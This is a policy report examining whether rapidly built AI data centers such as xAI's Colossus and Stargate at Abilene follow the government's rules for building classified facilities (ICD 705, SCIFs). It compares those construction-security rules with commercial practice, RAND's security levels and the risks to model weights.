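# Do Fast-Built AI Data Centers Follow Classified-Facility Construction Practices?

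## What is being built and what needs protecting

A frontier AI data center is a facility for training or running the most capable AI models. The largest hold hundreds of thousands of specialized chips and draw hundreds of megawatts or more, as much as a fair-sized city. Private companies build them quickly and on commercial terms. By contrast, when the US government builds rooms for its most closely held intelligence, its rules govern who may design the space, who may work on the site, how the builders handle plans and materials, and who inspects the result. Both kinds of building may now interest the same foreign intelligence services, so people who work on AI security have begun to ask whether commercial builders take similar precautions.

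### The building and the companies that build it

The shell is the simplest part, a wide building of steel and concrete that could pass for a warehouse. Electricity comes from a substation or on-site generators and passes through transformers and switchgear (equipment that routes power and cuts it off in a fault), with batteries to cover short interruptions. Nearly all of that power ends up as heat. Air can't carry enough of it away from the densest racks, so pumps circulate liquid past the chips and out to chillers or cooling towers. Industrial controllers run this equipment by reading temperatures and pressures, opening valves and tripping breakers. Engineers call these controllers operational technology to distinguish them from office computers, and the manufacturers often keep a remote connection to them for maintenance.

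The server halls hold the racks of AI chips, the storage, and a very fast network that lets the chips work together on one model. A separate management network connects to a small controller on each server that lets staff restart the machine or replace its basic software remotely. In *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank, lists this management layer among the gaps in common security standards, because an intruder who takes it over can spread across the whole cluster.

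Building an AI data center involves many companies. An owner, often a specialist developer, arranges the land, power supply and financing. A tenant, often a cloud company, leases the building and fills it with servers, and an AI laboratory may rent computing from that tenant. Some laboratories own their sites, so fewer companies are involved. Architects and engineers draw the plans. A general contractor runs the site and hires subcontractors for steel, electrical work, piping, controls and fiber, and those firms bring in smaller firms and agency workers. Transformers, chillers and server racks come from manufacturers in several countries, and some arrive as finished modules that the crew only has to connect.

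The laboratory whose model is at stake can thus be three or four contracts away from the electrician who pulls the cable. In *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Erich Grunewald and Asher Brass Gershovich see that distance as a security problem. They consider it one sign of an urgent weakness when responsibility for defending against it is split among several vendors and providers. They add that AI data centers depend on some components from China, which gives one likely adversary a place in the supply chain before construction starts.

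### Weights, training methods and availability

Training a model means adjusting an enormous set of numbers, called the model weights, until the model performs well. Whoever copies the weights can run the model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the research organization RAND (2024), explains that weights are a good target because producing them takes chips, data, engineering and research, while using stolen ones takes only the model's architecture and enough computing power to run it. The thief might work out the architecture from the weights themselves. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both leading models of their day, and put the cost of running a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments).

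A thief can also strip out the safety training that a developer adds to a model before release, as Lisa Thiergart (2025), who co-leads an industry task force on defending AI against top state attackers, pointed out in the talk *Security*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that thieves would also not face the legal, commercial and reputational pressures that restrain a company.

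Model weights run to terabytes, which is too much to memorize or read out over the phone, and hard to send over a network unnoticed. But a few terabytes fit on a drive that a person can carry in one hand, so it matters who gets into the building.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of frontier model weights as of December 2025. RAND had earlier counted at least one leak of a leading model, and arguably two, citing releases of Meta's and Mistral's models onto the internet. Neither involved a break-in at a data center. The lack of public cases is weak evidence that no such thefts have happened, because the national security experts whom RAND interviewed said the vast majority of the top-tier state attacks they knew of had never become public.

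Training methods need a different kind of protection. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes them as the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better, and identifies 44 ways an attacker could get at them. Methods are found in source code, documents, chat messages and people's heads, and a spy may need only a few lines of code, a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen. Most of that exposure is in offices and among staff, so even a perfectly built data center would only partly protect methods. Construction practice affects the security of the weights and the machinery more directly.

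Availability means that the machines keep running and that a training run produces the model it should. Sabotage threatens availability, and it changes which parts of the site matter. Someone after the weights has to reach the servers or their network, but someone who wants to stop a training run could attack a transformer or the cooling plant without entering a server hall, and construction drawings would help them choose where to attack. FAI also describes quieter sabotage, in which attackers tamper with the training data or with checkpoints, the saved copies from which a long run restarts after a fault. Thiergart worries that if rival countries draw level in AI, theft will become less useful and sabotage more so, and that slow, covert damage could waste months of work before anyone detected it.

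Specialists already rank the two dangers together. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society what mattered most, and a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets came top for importance. (Several of the paper's authors work for firms that sell AI security services, which they disclose.)

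### RAND's five security levels

RAND's 2024 study also provided the scale that most people in the field now use. It sorts attackers into five groups by skill and resources, and defines a security level, SL1 to SL5, by the strongest group a system can likely withstand. Each level has a benchmark of minimum measures, which includes everything required at the levels below it.

| Level | Attacks that the system can likely withstand | Examples of physical measures for the weights |
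|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted attacks by more experienced hackers | An ordinary cloud provider's data center |
| SL2 | Most opportunistic attacks by professionals, of moderate effort or without a specific target | Guards, entry for authorized people only, a log of visitors |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, disgruntled employees, industrial spies | Guards or locks at all times, sweeps for intruders and for unauthorized devices |
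| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state groups, of a kind that the top nations can mount more than 100 times a year | More guards, a record of all access, no devices near the weights, defenses against eavesdropping and simple TEMPEST attacks (spying on the signals that equipment gives off) |
| SL5 | Most of the handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority | Supervision of everyone who enters, rigorous inspection of devices, most communication switched off in hardware |

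The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) describes the SL5 attacker as the equivalent of 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and cautiously defined it as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop such operations. Its experts agreed closely about SL1 and SL2 but much less about the top of the scale, where some thought the SL3 measures were sufficient against every attacker and others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states.

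RAND designed the scale around the theft of weights and left out sabotage, so a high level does not ensure that the cooling will stay on. At SL5, preventing theft conflicts with keeping the site running. RAND would have a company accept an outage rather than connect an outside device to the isolated network to fix it. Most of the physical measures are also meant for a site already in operation. RAND addresses construction indirectly, by advising companies to secure the whole supply chain from SL3 upward, including the air conditioners, and by remarking that SL5 means rethinking how companies build data centers.

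In the most recent public estimate of the laboratories' security, the *Financial Times* reported on December 4, 2026 that security assessments placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) cites Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied both companies' practices, as saying they are "not even fully" at SL3. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026), the rating came from two unnamed people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify the story. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems.

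That objection affects the exact number more than the general picture. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026, as Faisal describes it, put sophisticated insiders and the most advanced state attacks outside the scope of its current safeguards, and added that no frontier developer meets that bar. Thiergart's personal estimate in May 2025 was similarly that most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with perhaps a few trying parts of SL4. The Institute for Security and Technology, which hosts Thiergart's task force, states in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that current best practice does not reach SL5. None of these estimates is for a particular building. A laboratory that rents its computing also depends on its landlord's locks and contractors.

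### Classified rules and commercial buildings

Information is classified when an authorized official judges that its release would damage national security and marks it Confidential, Secret or Top Secret. The most closely held intelligence is also labeled sensitive compartmented information, and people may normally handle it only in a government-accredited sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF). Officials can ordinarily classify only what the government owns, controls or has others produce for it. A commercial AI model does not normally qualify, however dangerous its developer thinks it is, so the SCIF rules do not automatically bind the companies that build its data center. Those rules would apply to a room on the same campus where a contractor handled classified intelligence.

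RAND's SL5 benchmark includes an entry for protection equivalent to what the government requires for Top Secret and sensitive compartmented information. Read literally, that entry points toward the rules for sensitive compartmented information facilities (SCIFs), which apply well before a room opens. It is harder to say how many of those rules make sense for a building the size of several warehouses.

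This report distinguishes between guarding a finished site and securing its construction. Operating security protects a working facility with fences, badges, cameras and patrols. Construction-phase security protects the design, materials, workforce and site before the facility opens. It includes controlling who receives the electrical drawings, checking materials such as cable trays on arrival, and monitoring who enters the server hall while the walls are still open. IAPS gives the clearest example of why construction-phase security might matter: an attacker can tamper with cables, cooling equipment or power systems before anyone installs them. Guards who start work when the site opens will not protect it from a device already hidden inside a wall.

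IAPS argues that building security in from the start is simpler and cheaper than retrofitting it, and sometimes the only way. This is plausible for protections that depend on the structure, such as shielding against leaked signals. FAI notes that data center standards rarely recommend enough shielding outside classified settings. Some omissions during construction will be expensive to undo or hard even to find. The argument is less plausible for guards, cameras or staff vetting, which a company can improve after a site opens.

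Whether fast-built AI data centers follow classified-facility construction practices is therefore three questions: do the builders follow such practices, does any law, lease or contract require it, and should they? The answers can differ. A company might voluntarily copy parts of the SCIF rules without saying so, since publishing a site's security plan would weaken it, so public silence is poor evidence of neglect on the site. A rule might exist but apply only to a few rooms. On the third question, Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser whom Mehta also quotes, holds that the government should make the laboratories do much more about security, but that leaves open whether the construction site is the place to spend the money.

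## What classified-facility construction requires

The rules for building a SCIF are public, and four documents hold most of what a builder needs to know. The founding one is ODNI's *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities*, a 2010 directive better known as ICD 705, which holds all of the intelligence agencies' SCIFs to uniform requirements. (ODNI is the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates those agencies.) ODNI's *Physical and Technical Security Standards for Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010), or ICS 705-1, sets the standards and assigns the duties. Measurements and methods are in the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021), the technical specification for short. For military projects, DoD's *SCIF/SAPF Planning,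 Design, and Construction* (2023), numbered UFC 4-010-05, pulls the other three together and adds the Defense Department's own rules. (SAPFs are similar rooms for special access programs, another tightly restricted class of secrets.)

It is hard to find out which version of ICD 705 is in force. Stolley, Griffin and Gilmore (2025) told landlords in *Leasing SCIF Space*, an alert from the law firm Holland & Knight, that ODNI had overhauled the directive earlier that year. They described mandatory radio shielding in walls, ceilings and doors, and expected many existing SCIFs to need a complete rebuild. But two days before that alert, Edwards (2025) noted in *ICD 705 Construction Security Requirements*, a blog post for a seller of mobile surveillance units, that the revised directive had not appeared on ODNI's website.

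Fisher (2026), in *Modernizing the Secure Area*, describes a January 2025 memorandum that required all US SCIFs and SAPFs to meet ICD 705 by the end of 2028. This was a major change for owners of older rooms, because ICS 705-1 had let SCIFs that predated the directive keep following the standards of their last accreditation. It changed little for new construction. The deadline has since softened. *ICD 705 POA&M Rescission* (2026), from Cushman & Wakefield, a property firm that works with government contractors, reports that a memo of May 4, 2026 withdrew the requirement for compliance plans, which many contractors had built around the 2028 date. It adds that version 1.5.1 of the specification still applies and that a revision is coming.

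Version 1.5.1 was still the one to follow in mid-2026, and Stolley and colleagues probably described changes that the government had discussed but not adopted. The version's construction chapters predate its July 2021 release, which only added a chapter on allied officers who work inside US SCIFs. DoD's criteria are also based on version 1.5.1, and any newer version takes precedence over them.

### From sponsor to signed contract

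Under ICS 705-1, all planning for a SCIF starts with sponsorship by an accrediting official, the government officer who will certify the finished room. For military projects, a commander applies to the service's security authority for concept approval. That authority has to confirm that the mission needs the room and that no existing SCIF would do.

Fisher, who manages facility security at Honeywell Aerospace, puts the number of secure rooms in the private sector at more than ten thousand, including simpler ones for ordinary classified work. But a company can't start the accreditation process by itself. It needs a government customer with intelligence for it to handle, and a laboratory that trains a commercial model usually has no such customer for its server halls. Most AI data centers therefore could not become accredited SCIFs today, even if their owners built them to the same physical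 standards.

Once the project has a sponsor, the accrediting official must review and approve the design concept, the security plan and the final design before construction starts. A site security manager serves as the single point of contact for security, inspects the site throughout the work, and must report any breach of the security plan to the accrediting official within three business days. The job can be full-time on a big project, but on a small one the accrediting official may let someone already on site do it as an extra duty. DoD gives the site security manager access to the site at any hour.

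The site security manager also writes the construction security plan, which sets out the protective measures for each phase of the project. No one may award a construction contract until the accrediting official has approved the plan. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center would like discussions to start even earlier, before anyone designs the building or orders materials. This order matters because a contractor who signs on ordinary terms has not priced in gate searches or hiring limits and will charge for them later. DoD urges planners to get a preliminary version of the plan early so that the budget covers the measures.

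This sequence is probably the hardest part of the system for a fast commercial project to copy. Developers competing for power and chips sign contracts as soon as they can, often before the design is finished, which a SCIF project can't do.

The plan determines whether drawings are open to the public, sensitive but unclassified, or classified. DoD is strict about protecting the fact that a particular address contains a SCIF. Nobody may post drawings that identify a SCIF to an open website or send them unencrypted over the internet, and designers can label the space "Restricted Area" or something equally vague. The results of a signal-leakage review are Confidential or higher when a document links them to a physical location, and unclassified when it gives only the room's ID number. Outsiders can therefore expect to learn very little about where SCIFs are, including any on an AI campus.

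### Who may design and build it

Inside the United States, builders qualify mostly by citizenship and immigration status. ICS 705-1 requires US companies using U.S. persons for both design and construction. In these rules, a U.S. person is a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident (a green-card holder) or one of certain others whom immigration law protects. The technical specification recommends that companies use US citizens, to reduce risk, but allows other U.S. persons. DoD requires companies to use either US citizens or other U.S. persons.

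When non-citizens work on the project, the accrediting official must make sure the plan includes mitigations. Read literally, this requirement covers green-card holders as well as foreign visitors. The rules for domestic projects do not list the mitigations, but escorting these workers or assigning them jobs well away from the secure walls would be obvious options.

These requirements are less demanding than a security clearance, which is granted only after the government investigates a person's background, finances and foreign contacts. A plumber can prove citizenship with a passport. Stricter rules apply only in narrow cases. DoD wants the people who install and maintain the alarms to be citizens who have passed a trustworthiness check. Workers who enter a SCIF that is already operating need a clearance or a cleared escort, although a temporary barrier between them and the classified information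 can relax that rule.

The national rules for building a new SCIF on US soil require a US firm and a crew of U.S. persons, but the workers do not need security clearances. A particular agency or program may require more, and the Defense Department has a separate manual with its own minimum for SCIF construction sites.

The rules for the site are similarly loose. ICS 705-1 requires access control but leaves its form to the construction security plan, so two SCIF projects could control access quite differently and both comply. The technical specification lists measures the plan *may* include: identity checks, random searches of people entering and leaving, signs banning cameras and weapons, barriers, and vehicle inspections.

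### Signals, inspections and accreditation

TEMPEST measures guard against spying that picks up the faint radio waves equipment gives off or the traces of its activity that it sends down power lines. The certified TEMPEST technical authority, a government specialist, reviews each project and recommends countermeasures. DoD wants this review requested during planning because, as ICS 705-1 explains, radio shielding costs significantly more to add after construction. IAPS made the same argument about security in general.

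The review often results in modest recommendations. On a military base inside the United States, DoD normally expects no more than "red/black separation", which means keeping equipment and cables that carry unencrypted classified data apart from those that carry encrypted or unclassified data. A SCIF may need more if it is off base, is near a foreign organization, or shares a wall with a private tenant. Designers need the accrediting official's approval to add shielded enclosures or other potentially expensive measures.

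In practice, the TEMPEST rules are the least settled part of the system, and a private company that wanted to copy them would struggle to say which ones to follow. Phil Chance, who runs a SCIF consulting firm, has worked on hundreds of projects but communicated directly with only one TEMPEST authority. In *An Adamo security expert explains what the DIA RF memo says*, he complains that there are too few of these reviewers and that their guidance varies from project to project. He recounts how the Defense Intelligence Agency ordered shielding for all existing and future SCIFs in November 2022 and withdrew the order four days later. In July 2023 the Navy required shielding for all its future SCIFs. Chance sells advice on this problem, but NISPPAC (2024) records a similar concern from a Northrop Grumman manager. At a November 2024 meeting of the government's advisory committee on classified contracting,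 the manager pointed to the lack of any government-wide policy for carrying out ICD 705 and TEMPEST.

Inspections take place while the walls are still open. Under DoD's checklist, the inspector confirms that each wall runs from the structural floor to the structural ceiling, that sealant fills the joints and the gaps around pipes, and that steel bars block the larger ducts. DoD also encourages photographing whatever the next layer will cover, including bare studs, insulation, the first sheet of wallboard, shielding, and each hole through the wall. The photographs speed up accreditation by showing that the construction matches the drawings. A later investigator could also compare them with the wall, but they would not reveal a device small enough to hide in a cable.

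At the end, the site security manager assembles a file containing the construction security plan, the TEMPEST paperwork and a long checklist covering the room's locks, alarms, walls and procedures. If the accrediting official is satisfied, the room becomes a SCIF, and every other intelligence agency has to accept it as one. Accreditation can lapse. According to Adamo Security's *What’s different in ICS 705-02, released in early 2022*, a change to the companion standard on accreditation lets officials decide case by case whether to re-accredit a room that has gone more than a year without it but has stayed under Secret-level control.

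### Stricter rules abroad

Many of the practices people associate with SCIF construction are for projects outside the United States, where the specification assumes a greater threat.

| Matter | Inside the United States | Outside the United States |
|---|---|---|
| General construction | US companies using US citizens or other U.S. persons, with mitigations for non-citizens | US companies using US citizens; on military sites the accrediting official may allow foreign workers |
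| Finish work, such as closing up walls and painting | No clearance needed for a new SCIF | Secret clearance in lower-threat countries, Top Secret in higher-threat ones |
| Technicians who watch the workers | Not required | Required when the contractors lack clearances |
| Guards on the construction site | If the accrediting official sees a need | Required |
| Buying, shipping and storing materials | Special procedures only if the accrediting official imposes them | Detailed rules |
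| Security in depth | Desirable, and can relax other standards | Mandatory |

The overseas chapters are written on the assumption that a hostile intelligence service will try to plant something in the building, as Soviet builders did at the US embassy in Moscow. Construction surveillance technicians hold Top Secret clearances and know both surveillance and the building trades. They begin watching uncleared workers by the time work on the SCIF starts. These workers provide personal details and, where local law allows, fingerprints. If one leaves the project in unusual circumstances, the accrediting official reviews the departure for signs of espionage.

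The rules control materials as closely as people. If nobody on site can inspect an item properly, either it must come by secure transport from the United States or another approved source, or cleared Americans must pick it at random from a local supplier's shelves. The buyers give no notice, don't say what the item is for, and avoid returning to the same supplier too often. Secure transport requires a constant escort or a container that reveals tampering. If the escort loses sight of a shipment, no one may use that shipment in the SCIF. Once materials arrive, cleared Americans keep them in a locked store until the crew needs them.

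Even abroad, uncleared workers do some of the construction. In a new building, they may install the main utilities while technicians watch, and general construction usually requires US citizenship but not a clearance. Clearances matter most when the crew closes the walls, because what is inside is hard to see afterward.

The SCIF rules for domestic construction do very little to prevent the tampering before installation that worried IAPS. They control who the builders are and who enters the site, but builders can buy cable from any supplier unless an accrediting official decides otherwise. The measures that would address the IAPS concern are in the chapters on overseas construction. Building an AI data center "like a SCIF" could therefore mean following either of two very different sets of rules, and a US project would ordinarily follow the less strict domestic set.

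### Ordinary walls, carefully built

Fisher points out that many secure areas look like everyday offices and laboratories, apart from heavy doors and strange-looking locks. Any commercial drywall crew could build the specification's standard wall, Wall A, which has three layers of ⅝-inch wallboard on metal or wooden studs, with sound insulation in between.

The extra work comes from building the wall carefully. The wall continues above the false ceiling to the structure overhead. The crew staggers the joints between the two inner layers, beds the metal track in sealant, fills every gap, and paints the whole surface, including the part above the ceiling tiles. The finish helps later inspections because ICS 705-1 requires any break-in through the wall to leave visible evidence.

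Two stronger versions resist forced entry for longer. Wall B adds steel mesh, welded or screwed to the studs every six inches, and Wall C adds half-inch plywood, glued and screwed. The specification lists all three designs as "suggested" and also accepts an existing wall of brick, concrete or cinderblock. Only a vault needs reinforced concrete eight inches thick or welded steel plate.

The type of wall required depends on how classified material is stored in the room. In closed storage, people lock all of it in a safe when they leave, while open storage allows it to stay out. A server hall is closest to open storage, because staff don't lock running servers in a safe when they leave. In the United States, open storage requires Wall B or Wall C, though Wall A is enough if the room has security in depth.

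Much of Wall A's construction controls sound. It is meant to keep loud speech inside the room from being understood outside, and DoD says this protects against accidental overhearing, not deliberate eavesdropping. ICS 705-1 requires sound protection only where people will discuss classified information, so a data hall full of loud fans has little need for it. Under version 1.5.1, a room needs radio shielding only where the TEMPEST authority calls for it, although Fisher describes a finished SCIF as essentially a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio waves.

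An AI hall's openings would be harder to bring into compliance than its walls. The specification calls for as few holes through the perimeter as possible and for electrical power to enter at a single point. Vents and ducts with an opening larger than 96 square inches, roughly ten inches by ten, generally need steel bars or grilles and an inspection hatch. Metal pipes may need an insulating section so that they do not carry signals out. These requirements are manageable for a conference room, but a hall with large coolant pipes and many heavy power feeds has far more to seal, and its designers would have to negotiate much of this with the accrediting official.

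DoD also advises designers to keep utilities and building support spaces outside the secure area. This helps protect information, because the people who service the chillers never need to enter. It is less suitable for an AI data center whose owner also fears sabotage, because the cooling plant and switchgear would be outside the SCIF perimeter. However, DoD has separate rules for backup power and for the cybersecurity of building controls.

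### Security in depth, mitigations and waivers

Accrediting officials have three ways to adapt the standards, and each affects how far a commercial campus could comply.

Security in depth means outer layers of protection that are likely to detect intruders before they reach the SCIF. One layer is enough, and it can be a military base, a contractor's compound with its own response force of U.S. persons, a building with controlled entrances, alarmed offices around the SCIF, or a fenced compound with guarded or otherwise controlled gates. If the accrediting official accepts it, the project can use the lighter wall, and guards get up to 15 minutes instead of five to answer an alarm in an open-storage room. A large AI campus with a fence and controlled gates might well qualify. But security in depth is meant to catch people who break in later, and it doesn't protect against a worker who entered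 with a valid badge during construction.

A mitigation is a different way of meeting a standard. A builder might replace a specified wall with some other construction, and the accrediting official has to document that the result is at least as secure. Mitigations aren't allowed for some items, such as the combination lock, which has to be a model that has passed government tests.

A project needs a waiver when it cannot meet a standard at all. The head of the intelligence agency, or someone the head designates, must approve it, and the request must explain why mitigations fall short, what risk remains and when the project expects to comply. ICS 705-1 reserves waivers for exceptional circumstances, and other agencies no longer have to accept a room that has one. A project also needs a waiver to *exceed* a standard, and must document a risk that justifies it, presumably to keep overcautious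 officials from adding unnecessary costs. An agency that wants embassy-grade precautions for an ordinary domestic room may therefore have to justify them.

### Four grades of adoption

A commercial builder can follow all, some or none of these requirements, so four grades are more useful than a yes-or-no answer for describing a site.

| Grade | Who signs off | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Formal accreditation | A government accrediting official | The full sequence: sponsorship, approval of the plan before contract award, inspections, certification |
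| Privately certified equivalent | An independent certifier with the power to refuse | The same sequence without a government sponsor, and without any standing as a SCIF |
| Selected measures | The owner, tenant or contractor | At least one precaution against spies or saboteurs during construction |
| None | Nobody | Only what builders do anyway against theft and accidents |

The private certifier's independence matters because a company can easily claim to meet SCIF standards. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center warns that manufacturers may be wrong when they advertise prefabricated rooms as built to those standards. A company that certified itself would belong in the "selected measures" category, no matter how many measures it listed.

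A fence and cameras alone don't count as selected measures. Theft costs the construction industry up to $1 billion a year, according to Edwards, so a large site is likely to have both whether or not its owner has considered a threat from China. Searching workers for hidden electronics would count, as would limiting the electrical drawings to named people or checking equipment for tampering on arrival.

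The grades describe procedure, not how hard a building is to attack. A commercial hall whose owner tracked every cable from the factory would have only selected measures, but its cables would be better protected than those in many accredited SCIFs in the United States.

Under the domestic rules, an old warehouse that an agency converts into a SCIF can still receive the top grade, formal accreditation, even though nobody checked the crew that poured the floor and anyone could have walked through the building since. The rules apply to renovations as well as new buildings, they accept solid existing walls, and the sequence starts when someone decides that a SCIF is needed. The accrediting official must approve the plan before the *conversion* contract is signed. If the owner finishes the conversion before looking for a sponsor, it is too late for that approval, and the project would need a waiver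 or some rebuilding. Abroad, turning uncontrolled space into a SCIF also requires maximum demolition and a sweep for hidden devices.

The other awkward case is a commercial hall with excellent guards, cameras and locks, built by a crew that nobody vetted. If the guards arrived on opening day, the grade is none, however good they are, because they provide operating security. If they searched workers and vehicles for hidden devices from the first day of building, the grade is selected measures. A lack of background checks alone would not have barred the same crew from building a new domestic SCIF, provided that they were U.S. persons working for a U.S. company and no agency had required more. But if nobody knew who the workers were, the project skipped the one check that the domestic rules require for every builder.

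## How Colossus, Stargate and other fast projects are built

The builders of the fastest AI data centers save time mainly by reusing an empty building or by starting construction before they finish the design. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, converted a closed factory in Memphis, Tennessee. The companies behind Stargate, OpenAI's data center program, started with bare ground in Abilene, Texas, and designed much of the campus as they built it.

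### Colossus and Colossus II

xAI's first large data center, Colossus, occupies a former Electrolux appliance factory in southwest Memphis. On September 2, 2024, as Fortune (2024) reported, Musk announced that xAI had brought a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips online that weekend, 122 days after starting. The figure reappears in SpaceX's *S-1/A*, the 2026 prospectus of the company that now owns xAI. SpaceX compares it with an industry benchmark of about two years for a 100-megawatt data center on undeveloped land. The comparison is generous to Colossus, which began with a factory's walls and roof already standing.

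It's unclear when the 122 days began. Counting back from that weekend gives early May, but Fortune reports that xAI didn't select the site until June. Measured AI's newsletter *xAI's Colossus Cluster* reports that the machine was online in July, which would move the start back to March. The date matters because a construction security plan has to exist before anyone signs the building contract, and outsiders can't tell when xAI signed. If the June date is right, xAI went from choosing a building to running the cluster in about three months.

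xAI then doubled the cluster to around 200,000 chips in roughly 92 more days, according to Data Center Frontier's *xAI’s AI Factories*, and did so inside the same building. Crews were therefore probably installing equipment a short walk from machines that were already training models. In an operating SCIF, those crews would have needed clearances, escorts or a barrier.

Colossus II, the successor to Colossus, consists of data centers in Memphis and neighboring Southaven, Mississippi. SpaceX says its first cluster took 91 days. Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* cites the research firm SemiAnalysis, which puts the time to reach 200 megawatts at six months, compared with around 15 months for large clusters built by firms such as Oracle and the developer Crusoe. Both figures for Colossus II could be right, since the first cluster may have been much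 smaller than 200 megawatts. By mid-2026, Colossus and Colossus II together provided about one gigawatt of computing power.

Contractors' liens, which are legal claims on a property for unpaid work, are good evidence of some of the companies that worked on Colossus. *Elon Musk Allegedly Stiffing Contractors on Huge Bills* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Darana Hybrid, an Ohio contractor, filed one for $18 million at the first Colossus and another for more than $118 million at the second. Two other companies, USW-Menard and TorcSill Foundations, filed claims totaling more than $2.2 million. Whether SpaceX owes the money is in dispute.

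Southaven also has the clearest public example of xAI's successor, now named SpaceXAI, building before an outside authority had agreed. Broadband Breakfast's *SpaceXAI Started Southaven Data Center Construction Without Water Permits, Mississippi Alleges* (2026) concerns the site of the $20 billion MACROHARDRR data center and neighboring property. The company had applied for permits to keep construction runoff out of public water. State regulators learned at a July 2026 meeting that it had already started work, and an inspection the next day confirmed this. Construction at the MACROHARDRR site seemed to have begun around the start of the year, although the property's last stormwater permit had expired in 2023.

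SpaceXAI went ahead without a stormwater permit that state law required, and regulators found out months later. The case is evidence about whether the company waits for required approvals, though a company that skips a stormwater permit may still search every worker at the gate. SpaceXAI told investors that the fines might reach $6.1 million, about 0.03% of the cost of MACROHARDRR, and that it was cooperating to settle the matter. A security approval with penalties of that size would be unlikely to delay a project on this schedule. Musk has since announced two more data centers for Southaven (Harress, 2026, *Two more SpaceXAI data centers planned for Southaven*).

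### Stargate at Abilene

In March 2024, about 25 people flew to the San Francisco office of Crusoe, the developer of the Abilene campus, and started sketching the design and schedule on a whiteboard. *Project Team Pushes Limits on Abilene Data Center Job*, an article in the construction trade magazine ENR, lists architects, structural engineers, and electrical and mechanical contractors among them. A superintendent at Rosendin, the electrical contractor, recalled that Crusoe told them to ignore how everyone else had built data centers.

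*OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, which the research group Epoch AI compiles from satellite images, public filings and company statements, dates the start of land clearing to the end of May 2024. Other accounts put the start in June or July, depending on what they count as construction. Epoch AI estimates that the first building was fully running around September 26, 2025, sixteen months after clearing began. This was fast, but slower than Crusoe had hoped. Data Center Dynamics had reported that the first two buildings would have power in the first half of 2025, and the second was not fully running until about December.

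The team saved time by working in parallel. Engineers at a subsidiary of DPR Construction, which ran the site, produced initial structural designs for the steel mill within two weeks and complete fabrication models in under six. Steel arrived within three months. DPR's own crews made the outer wall panels off site, using only four types for the 672 panels on each of the first two buildings. They enclosed each building in less than eight weeks. Inside, crews worked in several data halls at once and moved between them, so each hall took about ten months from the start of work to power.

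Six months into the project, Crusoe asked for eight buildings instead of two. The nearby substation could not power all eight, so the team added a 340-megawatt gas power plant and within weeks was designing it while buying turbines.

ENR counted 2,785 crew members on site in late July 2025 and expected a peak of nearly 5,000. DPR managed 60 subcontractors, and its two main partners, Rosendin and the mechanical contractor Southland Brandt, managed another 30 between them. Rosendin alone had more than 1,200 people on site and recruited from California to Maine. Crusoe later thanked 7,000 workers, according to w.media's *Crusoe tops off final AI data center in Abilene, Texas* (2025). That figure probably includes everyone who had worked on the campus, not the number on any one day.

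The chain of tenants changed during construction. When work began, before Stargate was announced, Oracle was to lease the site from Crusoe and sublease it to Microsoft, which would let OpenAI use it. The arrangement became simpler after the Stargate announcement in January 2025. Crusoe leases the campus, Oracle owns the chips, and OpenAI uses them. OpenAI would have had the most at stake in a construction security plan, but it was three leases away from the contractors when they met at the whiteboard.

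| Project | Start to first operation | Power | Workforce | Known builders | How it saved time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus | 122 days, from an unclear start | About 300 MW after expansion | Unclear | Darana Hybrid | Reused a factory |
| Colossus II | 91 days to the first cluster | About 1 GW together with Colossus | Unclear | Darana Hybrid | Reused existing sites |
| Stargate Abilene | About 16 months | 824 MW for the computers alone | Nearly 5,000 expected at peak | DPR, Rosendin, Southland Brandt | Overlapped design, construction and operation |

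Running data centers while they are still being built may matter more for security than how fast they are built. When the first Abilene building went live, satellite images showed trucks and construction equipment at the second. Epoch AI estimates that the last two of the eight buildings started running around November 2026, and Construction Digest reports that a third phase will continue until December 2027. If that date holds, builders will have worked beside OpenAI's running machines for more than two years.

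Abilene has had thousands of badge holders inside its campus fence at a time, which weakens the case for counting the fence as security in depth. Each building would need its own controlled boundary while work continued next door. Crusoe may well have provided such boundaries, since the owner of billions of dollars' worth of chips has ordinary reasons to keep builders away from them.

### Later campuses and temporary buildings

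Crusoe has kept its team of DPR, Rosendin and Southland together for a one-gigawatt campus near Amarillo, due in August 2027. DPR's project lead at Abilene was glad of Abilene's expansion because the same employees and crews could stay on. A stable workforce would also help security, because an owner that checked 5,000 people once could use many of them again instead of checking a new crew at every site.

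The Stargate site in Saline Township, Michigan, has a different labor arrangement. Obando (2026), in *Walbridge breaks ground on $16B Stargate data center*, reports that around 700 union workers will build the 250-acre campus under a project labor agreement, a contract that sets employment terms for everyone on a job before hiring begins. Such agreements usually cover pay, disputes and the supply of workers, but this one would also be a convenient place to require identity checks or searches. A union has some record of the people it refers to a job, and checks are also more manageable because the workforce is far smaller than Abilene's.

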